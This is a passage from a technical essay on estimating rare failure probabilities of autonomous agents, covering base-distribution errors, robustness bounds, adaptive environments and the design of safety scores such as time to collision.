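| Environment parameter | Distribution | Range |
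|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | $80 + 40B$ | 80 to 120 m |
| Offset from the lane centre | $0.5B - 0.25$ | 0.25 m either way |
| Heading relative to the road | $7.2B - 3.6$ | 3.6 degrees either way |
| Starting speed | $10 + 10B$ | 10 to 20 m/s |
| Weights of the driver network | $\mathcal{N}(\mu_0, \Sigma_0)$, 404 numbers | unbounded |

O'Kelly and colleagues chose the first four distributions and learned the fifth from data. The four they chose exclude a lot, though they look harmless. For example, no car starts stationary or faster than 72 km/h.

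The imitated drivers were filmed on the same stretch of road. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several networks to imitate them and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the networks' last-layer weights. They had fewer networks than weights, too few to estimate every correlation directly, so they used the graphical lasso, which sets most of the direct links between weights to zero. Each run draws a new set of weights from the fitted distribution.

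It isn't clear what the spread of this distribution represents. Networks trained on the same recordings differ partly because of randomness in training, and O'Kelly and colleagues describe their method as a way to model uncertainty in the weights, which is different from variation between people. If one driver in a thousand is drunk, the recordings may contain hardly any drunk driving, and there is no reason to expect the fitted normal distribution to give it the right probability.

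The OpenPilot test reused this driver model with new starting conditions and added weather. In each run, a single network drove all five other cars. If one driver in 100 is reckless and drivers are independent, about 5 percent of runs contain a reckless driver, nearly always just one. With a shared network, 1 percent of runs contain five reckless drivers and the other 99 percent contain none. The network receives no information about the weather, so these drivers don't slow down for rain. Water on the road is independent of rain, and the sun is always above the horizon, so $P_0$ contains no night driving.

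Starting speeds were also independent, between 15 and 25 m/s. For a given pair of cars, the chance that the one behind starts above 24 m/s and the one in front below 16 m/s is about 1 in 1,300, nearly eight times the estimated failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Neighbouring cars on a real highway tend to travel at similar speeds. If such large speed differences are much rarer than the model implies, some of OpenPilot's estimated failures may come from the independence assumption.

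### Encounter models built from radar

Aviation engineers have worked on this problem for longer. Katz and colleagues describe encounter models, which generate random pairs of aircraft flying close together and serve as $P_0$ for testing collision avoidance systems. Engineers have built these models since the 1980s, mainly from radar data. For the newest generation of systems, researchers used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

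They first search the tracks for encounters and extract the relevant variables. Then they fit a Bayesian network, a model in which each variable's probabilities depend on the values of certain others. This preserves relationships that independent draws would lose. For instance, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, and a model without that link would generate too many fast aircraft near the ground. One network generates the initial state of both aircraft, and a second, dynamic network generates each time step from the one before.

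Air traffic control often intervenes with both aircraft in an encounter, which correlates their paths, so models of controlled traffic generate the two trajectories jointly. Models of aircraft that fly by visual rules without coordination draw each trajectory separately.

Every run from such a model is an encounter, so $p$ is a probability per encounter. Converting it to a rate per flight hour requires multiplying by the number of encounters per hour, which comes from a separate source. The model can also be restricted to more dangerous encounters. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), every simulated encounter ends in a near mid-air collision unless the aircraft takes avoiding action. A failure probability of 0.1 per flight would be disastrous for an airline, but in that study it would mean that the system avoids nine in ten of these near mid-air collisions.

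Even nine months of radar data can't confirm the part of the model that covers the most dangerous situations. Katz and colleagues put the mid-air collision rate for jet transport at about one per 650 million flight hours, and jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year worldwide, so there is roughly one collision every nine years. Collisions in the model have to be built from more common pieces of flight, and there are too few real collisions to check whether the model produces them at the right rate.

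New kinds of aircraft have no ordinary traffic to record. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) notes that drones did not yet routinely fly beyond their operators' sight, so nobody could describe their encounters from observed behaviour. Katz and colleagues say that modellers must then rely on expert knowledge. Models also go out of date. TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large aircraft now carry, rests on assumptions about traffic density and aircraft performance that suited the 1990s. As traffic grew, it became prone to unnecessary alerts, especially around busy airports.

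### Errors in the middle and errors in the tail

Some mistakes in $P_0$ do limited damage. Take the OpenPilot weather model, in which about 42 percent of runs have rain, and suppose the true share is 10 percent while everything else within rainy and dry runs is right. Rainy failures then deserve $0.10/0.42 = 0.24$ times their present weight, and dry ones $0.90/0.58 = 1.55$ times. The corrected $p$ must lie between 0.24 and 1.55 times the old estimate, whatever the agent does. More generally, if the true distribution $Q$ has density $q$, then

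$$\inf_x \frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)} \;\le\; \frac{Q(f(X)<\gamma)}{P_0(f(X)<\gamma)} \;\le\; \sup_x \frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

This is useful only if the density ratio stays bounded, and in the tails it often doesn't.

Suppose $X$ is a single number with a standard normal distribution and the agent fails when $X > 4$. Then $p = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the true mean is 0.5 instead of 0, the failure probability is $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$, about 7 times as high. If the mean and variance are correct but the true distribution is a Student t with 5 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the failure probability is $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$, about 56 times as high.

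Mistaking a Student distribution for a normal one is the more harmful of these errors, and it is also harder to detect. A hundred observations are enough to detect a mean shift of 0.5, since the standard error of their average is 0.1. But the two distributions are hard to tell apart near the mean, because the normal has 95.4 percent of its probability within two standard deviations and the Student has 95.1 percent. Even if the Student distribution is the true one, 500 observations have about a 40 percent chance of containing no value above 4.

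For errors in a parameter, such as the mean of $X$, a tester can calculate the effect. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, use the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to a parameter $\theta$ of the distribution:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(X)}{\partial \theta}\;\middle|\; f(X)<\gamma\right].$$

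The right-hand side is an average over failures. In the normal example with $\theta$ as the mean, the quantity in brackets is $X$, and the average of $X$ among failures is 4.2. Raising the mean by 0.01 therefore raises $p$ by about 4.2 percent. A tester who has a representative sample of failures can compute this average for every parameter of $P_0$ without running another simulation, and then focus data collection on the parameters that most affect $p$.

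One can still bound the derivative without a sample of failures. The textbook bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$ and gives 178 in this example, which Dupuis and colleagues would call "rather useless". Their own bound gives $\sqrt{2\log(1/p)} = 4.6$, close to the true 4.2, and holds for every event of the same probability. However, a derivative covers only small changes within the chosen family, so a derivative with respect to the mean of a normal distribution doesn't cover a change to a Student t.

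### The worst case near $P_0$

Distributional robustness handles errors of unknown form. Instead of trusting $P_0$, the tester considers every distribution within some distance of it and reports the highest failure probability among them. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_0) = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}\,dx,$$

which is zero if $Q$ and $P_0$ are the same and infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to anything that $P_0$ rules out.

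The worst case has a simple form. Let $q^*$ be the failure probability under $Q$. The cheapest way to raise it from $p$ to $q^*$ is to scale up the probability of all failing settings by one factor and scale down everything else by another, since any further rearrangement increases the divergence without adding failures. So the worst case within divergence $\eta$ is the largest $q^*$ that satisfies

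$$q^*\log\frac{q^*}{p} + (1-q^*)\log\frac{1-q^*}{1-p} \;\le\; \eta.$$

The worst-case failure probability depends only on $p$ and $\eta$, not on the agent or the shape of the failure region. For $p = 10^{-5}$ and $\eta = 0.01$, it is about $2.3\times 10^{-3}$, roughly 230 times the estimate. Once $\eta$ reaches $\log(1/p)$ (11.5 here), failure is certain in the worst case.

Moving the mean of a standard normal by 0.14 gives a divergence of 0.01, which is small. The table compares this shift with the others, using the earlier example of failure above 4.

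| Distribution of $X$ | Divergence from standard normal | Probability above 4 | Multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| Normal with mean 0.14 | 0.01 | $5.7\times10^{-5}$ | 1.8 |
| Worst case | 0.01 | $2.9\times10^{-3}$ | 90 |
| Student t, equal variance | 0.047 | $1.8\times10^{-3}$ | 56 |
| Normal with mean 0.5 | 0.125 | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ | 7 |

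An ordinary shift in the mean nearly doubles $p$, while the worst case at the same divergence multiplies it by 90. That worst case requires an error in $P_0$ that singles out the settings where this particular agent fails, and there is no reason to expect a natural error to do that. But the Student distribution is closer to the normal than the mean shift of 0.5 is, and it increases $p$ far more. An error can therefore multiply $p$ by a large factor without being tailored to the agent.

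Are such bounds too loose to use? As estimates of the failure probability, I think the arithmetic leaves little doubt that they are.

With $\eta = 0.01$, reducing $p$ by a factor of 100,000, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$, lowers the worst case only by a factor of about three, from $2.3\times10^{-3}$ to $6.8\times10^{-4}$.

Shrinking $\eta$ helps only if somebody can justify the smaller value. To keep the worst case below twice the estimate at $p = 10^{-5}$, $\eta$ has to be under $4\times10^{-6}$. Fitting $d$ parameters to $N$ observations typically leaves a divergence of about $d/(2N)$, even if the family of distributions is exactly right. For the 404 means in the highway driver model, reaching $4\times10^{-6}$ would take about 50 million independent examples of driver networks, and O'Kelly and colleagues had fewer than 404. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal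 Logic Specifications* (2025) says the radius is often not exactly known in advance and treats it as a setting the user can adjust.

The literature on extreme values reaches a similar verdict. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, prove that around common reference distributions, every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood contains distributions with unrealistically heavy tails, however small its radius. Some worst-case averages then become infinite, and they call such analyses "neither useful nor interesting". They recommend a family of stricter divergences that penalise large density ratios more heavily. One member of this family limits $\rho = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(q(X)/p_0(X))^2] - 1$, and its worst case is

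$$q^* = p + \sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

The same mean shift of 0.14 corresponds to $\rho = 0.02$. For $p = 10^{-5}$, the worst case is then $4.6\times10^{-4}$, which is 46 times the estimate instead of 230 times. However, $\rho$ is infinite for the Student distribution measured against the normal, so no neighbourhood of this kind contains it. The bound is tighter partly because it excludes the heavy tails that a cautious tester might worry about.

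Wasserstein distance instead measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so a distribution can be close to $P_0$ even if it includes settings that $P_0$ rules out. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, find that Wasserstein neighbourhoods are fairly large. For heavy-tailed models, the rate at which the worst-case tail falls off doesn't depend on the tail of the reference model. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) gets a more practical bound by assuming that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the disturbances. One then samples from the original distribution and raises the failure threshold by $L$ times the neighbourhood's radius. Time to collision violates that assumption, because it jumps from infinity to a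 finite value when two paths that narrowly missed each other begin to cross.

Knowing only a few averages of the disturbances gives even weaker results. In one example from *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026), an uncertainty of 0.008 in those averages was enough to raise the upper bound on the failure probability to about 0.91.

Engineers can learn more by estimating $p$ under specific alternatives to $P_0$, such as heavier rain, correlated speeds or a fatter-tailed distribution of reaction times. This shows which assumption the result depends on, and they can check each alternative against measurements. It gives no guarantee against alternatives that nobody thought of.

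### A verified controller with a small push

The Mountain Car experiment, for example, tests one specific alternative. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. It receives 100 points for reaching the goal and loses $0.1u^2$ at each step for applying power $u$. The proof covered starting positions from $-0.59$ to $-0.4$ and also showed that the car reaches the goal in under 115 steps. Sinha and colleagues drew positions uniformly from this interval, so the random push at the start (standard deviation 0.01) was the only departure from the proof's conditions. This push raised the failure probability from exactly zero to $1.6\times10^{-5}$.

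No Kullback–Leibler bound could have covered this change. The original distribution allows only zero velocity and the new one almost never produces it, so the divergence between them is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is small, but a bound based on it requires knowing how fast the reward can change with the starting velocity. Sinha and colleagues found that the failing region has an extremely irregular shape, which makes that rate hard to guess.

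"Small" also depends on the units. The velocity changes at each step according to

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.0015\,u_k - 0.0025\cos(3s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the position. A push of 0.01 is as much as gravity can add in four steps. That is a modest disturbance in an episode lasting up to 115 steps, but it isn't a rounding error. A curve of $p$ against the size of the push would be more useful to an engineer than a single value, because it would show whether failures appear gradually or begin suddenly at some velocity.

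### Setting the noise at its permitted limit

Measuring $P_0$ is expensive, and sometimes a tester can replace the measurement with a specification. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Real sensor noise is complex, skewed and specific to the hardware. Instead of measuring it, they use a normal distribution with mean zero and treat it as an upper bound on what the perception system may produce. Its standard deviations in metres are

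$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the distances to the other vehicle along and across the road. At 50 metres ahead, the typical error along the road is 2 metres.

This approach is attractive because the results apply to a requirement instead of one sensor. Warner and colleagues reason that a sensor meeting the requirement produces disturbances no larger than the simulated ones, so the truck's safety "should be as good or better". If they are right, the failure probability at the limit is an upper bound for every compliant sensor, and the manufacturer can change suppliers without repeating the analysis.

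This reasoning relies on the unstated premise that reducing the noise never makes failure more likely. If $p(\sigma)$ is the failure probability at noise level $\sigma$, the premise is that $p(\sigma_1) \le p(\sigma_2)$ whenever $\sigma_1 \le \sigma_2$. Warner and colleagues don't test this premise.

In the simplest case, the truck crashes only when an error exceeds some fixed size, so less sensor noise means fewer crashes. But software often treats large errors differently from moderate ones. Suppose a position error between 0.8 and 1.2 metres misleads the planner, while a larger error looks implausible and makes the truck slow down. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres, 7.0 percent of readings fall in the dangerous range, compared with 9.7 percent for a better sensor with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The better sensor is more dangerous because fewer of its errors are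 large enough for the software to catch.

Real systems change their behaviour in this way. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS withholds its advice to manoeuvre when it is highly uncertain about the other aircraft's track. A somewhat better sensor could bring the uncertainty below the cut-off, so that the pilot receives advice based on a track that is still rather poor. More advice is probably safer on the whole, but one needs to establish that by testing.

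A second difficulty is that the simulated noise is independent from one time step to the next, so it tends to average out. A real sensor might instead be wrong by half a metre in the same direction all day. Each of its errors would be well within the limit of 2 metres. But the average of 100 independent errors at that limit exceeds half a metre in a given direction only about 0.6 percent of the time. This matters for the truck because Warner and colleagues found that a sustained leftward bias was necessary to induce a collision in their scenario. A compliant sensor with a constant offset could routinely produce a sustained bias that the simulated noise, supposedly an upper bound, almost never produces.

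Testers can check whether $p$ rises steadily with noise by estimating it at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the permitted level. They can also add limits on constant offsets and on correlation over time to the specification, then simulate noise at those limits. Without these steps, the estimate at the noise limit applies only to one particular kind of noisy sensor.

### Adversaries and environments that adapt

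Everything so far assumes that nobody is choosing the environment to make the agent fail. An attacker chooses $X$ instead of drawing it from $P_0$. If an agent fails in one setting in 100,000 and an attacker can find and recreate such a setting, the attacker can make it fail every time. Assessing the risk from attacks therefore requires determining which settings an attacker can create and whether the agent fails in any of them, which is a problem for falsification or verification.

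Attackers can matter even if they are rare. If a share $\varepsilon$ of runs involves an attack that succeeds with probability $s$, the overall failure probability is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon s.$$

With $p = 10^{-5}$, one successful attack in 10,000 runs makes the total failure probability 11 times as high. Nobody can determine $\varepsilon$ from past traffic, because it depends on what attackers stand to gain and may grow once a method becomes public. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that tools for finding rare failures could help attackers, but they expect attackers to prefer simpler search methods that ignore how often a failure would occur naturally.

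People without hostile intentions also respond to an agent. Simulated drivers can react within a run, but their habits stay the same from one run to the next. Real drivers may learn that a certain kind of car always gives way and begin cutting in front of it. Suppose sharp cut-ins occur in one run in 1,000 and the agent fails in 1 percent of them, so $p = 10^{-5}$. If drivers learn to exploit the agent's caution and cut-ins rise to one run in 50, $p$ becomes $2\times10^{-4}$ even though the software is unchanged, and repeating the old test would still give $10^{-5}$.

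In such cases the base distribution depends on the agent. Suppose $P_a$ is the distribution of environments after agent $a$ has been in use for a while, and $f_a$ is the agent's safety score. The relevant failure probability is then $P_a(f_a(X) < \gamma)$. Two agents that face the same $P_0$ in testing may face different distributions in use, so the agent that was safer in testing could be the more dangerous one after deployment. Developers can't determine this from recordings made before deployment. They have to release the agent gradually, collect new data and re-estimate $P_a$ as they go.

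*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes a formal check for the monitoring step. It compares ranges of probabilities in the verified model with ranges estimated from new trajectories, and treats the environment as changed if the ranges don't overlap. This can detect changes in events that are common enough to appear in the new trajectories. In 1,000 runs, the rise in cut-ins would produce about 20 instead of 1. But if a fatal road condition goes from one run in a million to one in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 runs will almost certainly not include it, before or after the change.

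If the environment only switches between scenarios that the tester has already listed, the tester can bound the error probability without knowing how often each one occurs. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) derives a bound that holds for any order of the listed scenarios and depends on the length of the sequence. The bound assumes that the current conditions and the state of the system fully determine the distribution of perception errors, and it doesn't cover scenarios missing from the list.

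## The safety score

The base distribution determines how often each situation comes up, and the safety score $f$ determines which of the resulting runs count as failures. Most rare-event methods also use the score to guide their search, picking the lowest-scoring runs that didn't fail and looking for failures near them. A score that defines the adverse event perfectly can still be useless for this search if it doesn't rank the runs that didn't fail by how close they came to failing.

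Suppose again that $X$ is a single number with a standard normal distribution and that the agent fails when $X > 4$, so that $p = 3.2\times10^{-5}$. Here are three scores, each with a threshold of 0:

$$f_1(x) = 4 - x, \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x \le 4\\ -1 & x > 4\end{cases} \qquad f_3(x) = \begin{cases} e^{x} & x \le 4\\ -1 & x > 4\end{cases}$$

All three functions are negative when $x > 4$ and at or above zero otherwise, so they give the same $p$. Suppose we draw 1,000 runs, which will probably include no failures. Under $f_1$, the runs with the largest $x$, around 3, score lowest, so a search that varies those runs moves toward the failures above 4. Under $f_2$, every run scores 1, so the scores can't guide the search. Under $f_3$, the runs with the most negative $x$ score lowest, so the search moves away from the failures.

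### Time to collision

For two vehicles in line, the time to collision is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the measure to Hayward in 1972. If a car travelling at 25 m/s is 30 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s, the time to collision is 6 seconds. If the gap isn't closing, the time to collision is infinite.

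The same time to collision can describe very different dangers. A car closing at 5 m/s from 5 metres away and a car closing at 20 m/s from 20 metres away are both 1 second from a collision. A car that brakes at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to lose a closing speed of $v$, so braking prevents the crash only if the time to collision is at least $v/2a$. For hard braking at 8 m/s², that minimum is 0.31 seconds for the slower car and 1.25 seconds for the faster one. The slower car has plenty of time to brake, but the faster one can no longer avoid the crash by braking and would hit with up to 16 times the slower car's energy. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such scores, lists variants that address each problem, including one that measures how long the driver can still wait before braking and another that multiplies a version of time to collision by an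 estimate of severity.

Tailgating is a worse case. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s with 2 metres between them have an infinite time to collision, the safest possible score. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it within about 0.7 seconds unless it reacts. The score fails as a guide for the search because it doesn't show that braking by the front car could have caused a crash. It is still defensible as a definition of the event, since nothing bad happens in a run where the front car never brakes.

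The review also warns that time to collision tracks the real probability and severity of accidents much less closely at junctions. Two cars that cross a junction at right angles, half a second apart, can have an infinite time to collision throughout, because they would never touch if they kept their speeds constant. Their post-encroachment time, the interval between one car leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it, is half a second.

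Taking the minimum over a run also ignores duration. A run that dips to 0.9 seconds for an instant scores worse than one that stays at 1 second for six seconds. A tester could instead add up the shortfall below some target over time, which would reverse the ranking. The review finds no aggregate that is best in general and recommends experiments to compare different aggregates.

### Distance, braking and temporal logic

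Norden and colleagues mention simpler scores, including the minimum distance to any other object and the negative of the peak acceleration. Minimum distance is finite even when two paths narrowly miss, so it can be a better guide at junctions. But it ignores speed, so a car that stops half a metre behind another in a queue scores worse than one that passes a cyclist at 25 m/s with a metre to spare.

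Peak deceleration measures hard braking, which can hurt passengers and cause rear-end collisions, but it misses crashes in which the car doesn't brake. In the sunlight crash that Norden and colleagues examined, OpenPilot accelerated into the car in front. If the score were based on braking alone, that run could have received the same score as a gentle drive.

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about what must happen over time, such as "the gap to the next vehicle always exceeds 2 metres". The robustness of a run is the margin by which it meets the requirement, and is negative if the run violates it. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger. If the requirement also says that the speed always stays below 30 m/s, the robustness is

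$$\rho = \min\Big(\min_t\,[d(t) - 2],\; \min_t\,[30 - v(t)]\Big),$$

where $d$ is the gap and $v$ the speed. A run with a smallest gap of 3 metres and a top speed of 29.5 m/s has margins of 1 and 0.5, so its robustness is 0.5 and a search will try to make the car speed. If the tester writes the speed limit in kilometres per hour, the second margin becomes 1.8, the robustness becomes 1, and the search tries to close the gap instead. The choice of units changes nothing about $p$, but it changes where the search looks. And robustness misses any harm that nobody wrote into the requirement, which in this example includes hitting a pedestrian.

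### Why the 2018 test found so many sideswipes

In their highway test, O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the agent's car to the edge of the other vehicle. A run ended when the outlines of two vehicles touched, so the score was still above zero at impact.

A car 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has its centre 2.4 metres from its front bumper and 0.9 metres from its side. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a frontal crash therefore scores 0.48 seconds and a sideswipe 0.18 seconds. To score below 0.2 seconds, a frontal crash needs a closing speed above 12 m/s, but a sideswipe needs only 4.5 m/s. O'Kelly and colleagues used thresholds between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds, and they noted that the dangerous events included frequent sideswipes because of how they had defined the score. An engineer who took the list of failures at face value might have spent months on lane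 keeping because of that definition.

The score also ranked some runs in the wrong order. O'Kelly and colleagues published recordings of a crash that scored 0.56 seconds and a run without a crash that scored 0.23. Any threshold high enough to count that crash also counts the run without one, so no threshold gives the probability of a crash. The later OpenPilot test measured from outline to outline, so every crash scores zero, whatever its direction.

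### Several harms in one number

Norden and colleagues acknowledge that using a single score introduces a bias. They suggest using several scores or drawing the score at random, but either would reveal more about the agent to the tester, and manufacturers may want to keep the agent's workings confidential.

If a tester has several scores $f_j$ with thresholds $\gamma_j$, one way to combine them is

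$$f(x) = \min_j\,\big[f_j(x) - \gamma_j\big],$$

with a threshold of 0. A run then fails if any of the harms occurs, and $p$ lies between the largest of the separate probabilities and their sum. The event is clear, but the number hides the mix. An agent that causes 90 scraped bumpers and 10 deaths in ten million runs has the same $p$ as one that causes 10 scraped bumpers and 90 deaths.

Weighted sums are worse, because good behaviour in one respect can offset a disaster in another. Suppose the score is ten times the minimum time to collision in seconds, minus the peak deceleration in m/s². A car that hits another without braking scores 0. A car that makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s² and avoids a crash with half a second to spare scores $5 - 8 = -3$, so it ranks as less safe than the car that crashed.

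It's better to estimate a probability $p_j$ for each harm. Anyone who needs a single figure can then assign a severity $c_j$ to each harm and compute the expected harm, $\sum_j c_j p_j$. The severities are still somebody's judgement, but readers can see them and change them without running another simulation. However, a search aimed at minor collisions may find few fatal ones, so each serious harm may need a separate search.

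### Whether the score should consider blame

Time to collision does not depend on who caused the danger, which suits O'Kelly and colleagues because fault is hard to define. Assigning blame can also hide dangerous driving. If a car brakes sharply for shadows and keeps getting hit from behind, a rule that always blames the car behind would give the braking car a perfect record, while time to collision would reflect every one of those crashes.

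However, unavoidable crashes can hide an improvement. Suppose that in ten million test settings, an old and a new version of an agent both crash in the same 80, where a crash is unavoidable. The old version also crashes in 20 other settings, and the new version in 10. The new version has half as many avoidable crashes, but $p$ has fallen by only 10 percent, from $1.0\times10^{-5}$ to $0.9\times10^{-5}$.

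The tester can separate the two without defining fault by running both versions on the same settings. The 80 shared crashes then cancel, and only the 30 settings where the versions differ affect the comparison. Some of the 80 may come from a flaw that both versions share, and rerunning them with a skilled reference driver in place of the agent would help to find these. Choosing that driver requires a judgement much like blame, about how well one ought to drive. But the tester makes this judgement after finding the failures, and anyone who disagrees can sort them again. If blame is part of $f$, a crash that the rule excuses never appears among the failures, so nobody reviews it. I think this is reason enough to leave blame out of the score.

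### Events that either happen or don't

Some failures have no obvious degrees. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language-model agent whose commands together delete important data. They fix the prompt, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, the words and word fragments it produces one at a time.

Let $f$ be 0 if the run deletes important data and 1 otherwise, with a threshold of one half. This defines the event exactly once somebody has decided which data are important. When used as a guide, $f$ is the same as $f_2$ from the start of this section. If $p = 10^{-7}$, a tester should expect one failure in ten million runs, and all the other runs score 1.

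A tester could add stages to the score by hand, for instance 3 at the start, 2 once the agent opens the folder, 1 once it has permission to delete files, and 0 after the deletion. This helps with failures that pass through those stages. But the agent might write a clean-up script with a mistake in a file path, and the score would jump from 3 to 0. A search that concentrates on runs with a score of 1 will rarely find that failure, and the estimate of $p$ may leave it out.

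### The ideal guide

The best guide is the probability that the run will eventually fail, given everything that has happened so far. If $y_{1:\ell}$ stands for the first $\ell$ steps of the run, the guide is

$$g(y_{1:\ell}) = \mathbb{P}(\text{failure} \mid y_{1:\ell}).$$

Suppose the agent opens the folder in 1 percent of runs, deletes the data in 0.1 percent of those, and never deletes anything otherwise. Then $g$ is $10^{-5}$ at the start, $10^{-3}$ once the folder is open, and 1 after the deletion. Because $g$ rises with danger, the matching safety score is $1-g$. Opening the folder is progress towards failure, and $g$ rises by the right amount when it happens, whereas the yes-or-no score does not change.

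Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, worked out how much the guide matters for one version of multilevel splitting. This version repeatedly discards the least advanced run and replaces it with a branch of another. It treats runs at the same level as interchangeable, which is correct if the guide is $g$, because those runs then all have the same chance of failing. With any other guide, runs at the same level may have very different chances of failing, and the estimate depends on which ones happen to get copied.

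Cérou and colleagues show that, for a large number $N$ of starting runs, the variance of the estimate lies between $p^2\log(1/p)/N$, which the ideal guide $g$ achieves, and $2p(1-p)/N$. For $p = 10^{-5}$ and a relative error of 10 percent, the method needs about 1,150 starting runs and 13,000 branches with $g$. At the upper limit, it would need 20 million starting runs, twice as many as naive Monte Carlo, not counting branches.

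Unfortunately, computing $g$ already includes the problem that the tester set out to solve. Before the first step nothing has happened yet, so $g$ is simply $p$. Later values are no easier, since each is an average over everything that could come next:

$$g(y_{1:\ell}) = \sum_{u} \mathbb{P}(u \mid y_{1:\ell})\; g(y_{1:\ell}, u),$$

where $u$ runs over the possible next steps. GPT-2 Small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step. Yang and colleagues point out that this gives about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of just ten tokens. Physicists and chemists have the same difficulty with $g$, which they call the committor function. For the continuous random processes that they study, finding it usually means solving a partial differential equation, which Cérou and colleagues describe as much harder than estimating $p$.

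An approximation of $g$ can still help. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) estimates $g$ from data and uses the estimate as the guide, which can give more precise results than a score chosen by hand. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) notes that $g$ also determines the best proposal for importance sampling, so a good approximation is useful for that method too. But when failures are rare, data for learning $g$ are scarce, since on average only one in $1/p$ ordinary runs fails.

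*Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) found that guides other than $g$ could make the variance peak sharply and the estimate converge much more slowly than usual. A poor guide can also go unnoticed, because one that leads to one kind of failure and misses another produces a plausible estimate that is too low. *A rare event algorithm links transitions in turbulent flows with activated nucleations* (2018) says that users notice a bad guide immediately because the algorithm fails to produce the rare event efficiently, which is true of a guide that doesn't lead to any failure. The same paper recommends trying several different scores, and a disagreement between their estimates would expose some of the guides that miss a kind of failure.

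Yang and colleagues use a yes-or-no event to define $p$ and a separate search signal to guide the sampling. The signal has to vary among runs that don't fail, and increasing it should tend to make failure more likely. It also has to be high for all the important kinds of failure, because the search will seldom produce a kind with a low signal, and this can make the estimate badly unstable. The signal can be high for many harmless runs too, but these only waste computation, since the yes-or-no event is zero for them.

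For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, they suggest a signal that measures how likely the model is to issue the delete command. Every such failure includes that command, so the signal covers them all, along with many unsuccessful attempts. This example is only an illustration. Their experiments used events whose probabilities they could check, and in preliminary tests the error grew as the signal became broader than the event.

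### Gradients and surrogate models

Some methods use the gradient $\nabla f$, which shows how fast the score changes with each environment parameter and therefore the direction that makes a test more dangerous. Sinha and colleagues' method requires $f$ to have a gradient everywhere except on a set of settings with probability zero. This permits kinks, such as the points where the nearest vehicle changes from one car to another, because a random draw almost never lands exactly on one.

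A score can meet this condition and still have a useless gradient. The yes-or-no score $f_2$ meets it, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. Time to collision has a similar problem in runs where no two vehicles are ever on course to collide. The score is infinite in those runs, and if the tester caps it at 10 seconds, the gradient is zero.

Even a useful gradient can ruin an estimate. Sinha and colleagues show this with two independent standard normal parameters and the score

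$$f(x) = -\min(|x_1|,\, x_2), \qquad \gamma = -3.$$

The agent fails when $x_2$ is above 3 and $x_1$ is either above 3 or below $-3$, which has a probability of $3.6\times10^{-6}$. Following the gradient downhill increases whichever of $x_2$ and $|x_1|$ is smaller until the two are equal, so all the samples collapse onto the two lines $x_2 = |x_1|$. The samples can still find a failure, but they no longer represent the two-dimensional failure regions. The usual correction for this collapse relies on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere here, so they don't reflect the collapse. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by using the gradient only in moves that preserve volume.

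Many simulators can't supply a gradient. The racing game in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues includes a rendering engine, which makes differentiation difficult. Estimating a single gradient by changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the game would take 25 runs for its 24 parameters, at up to a minute each. The OpenPilot test would need 427 runs. The researchers instead fitted a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of $f$ that is quick to compute. They used a Gaussian process, which predicts the score at untested settings and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The prediction is a smooth formula, so it is easy to differentiate.

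If the surrogate only proposes moves and the real simulator's score decides whether to accept them, the surrogate's errors slow the search but don't bias the result in the long run. If the surrogate also decides which runs count as failures, its errors enter the estimate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) corrects for these errors with a few hundred simulator runs, much as SureSim corrects simulated robot trials with a few real ones.

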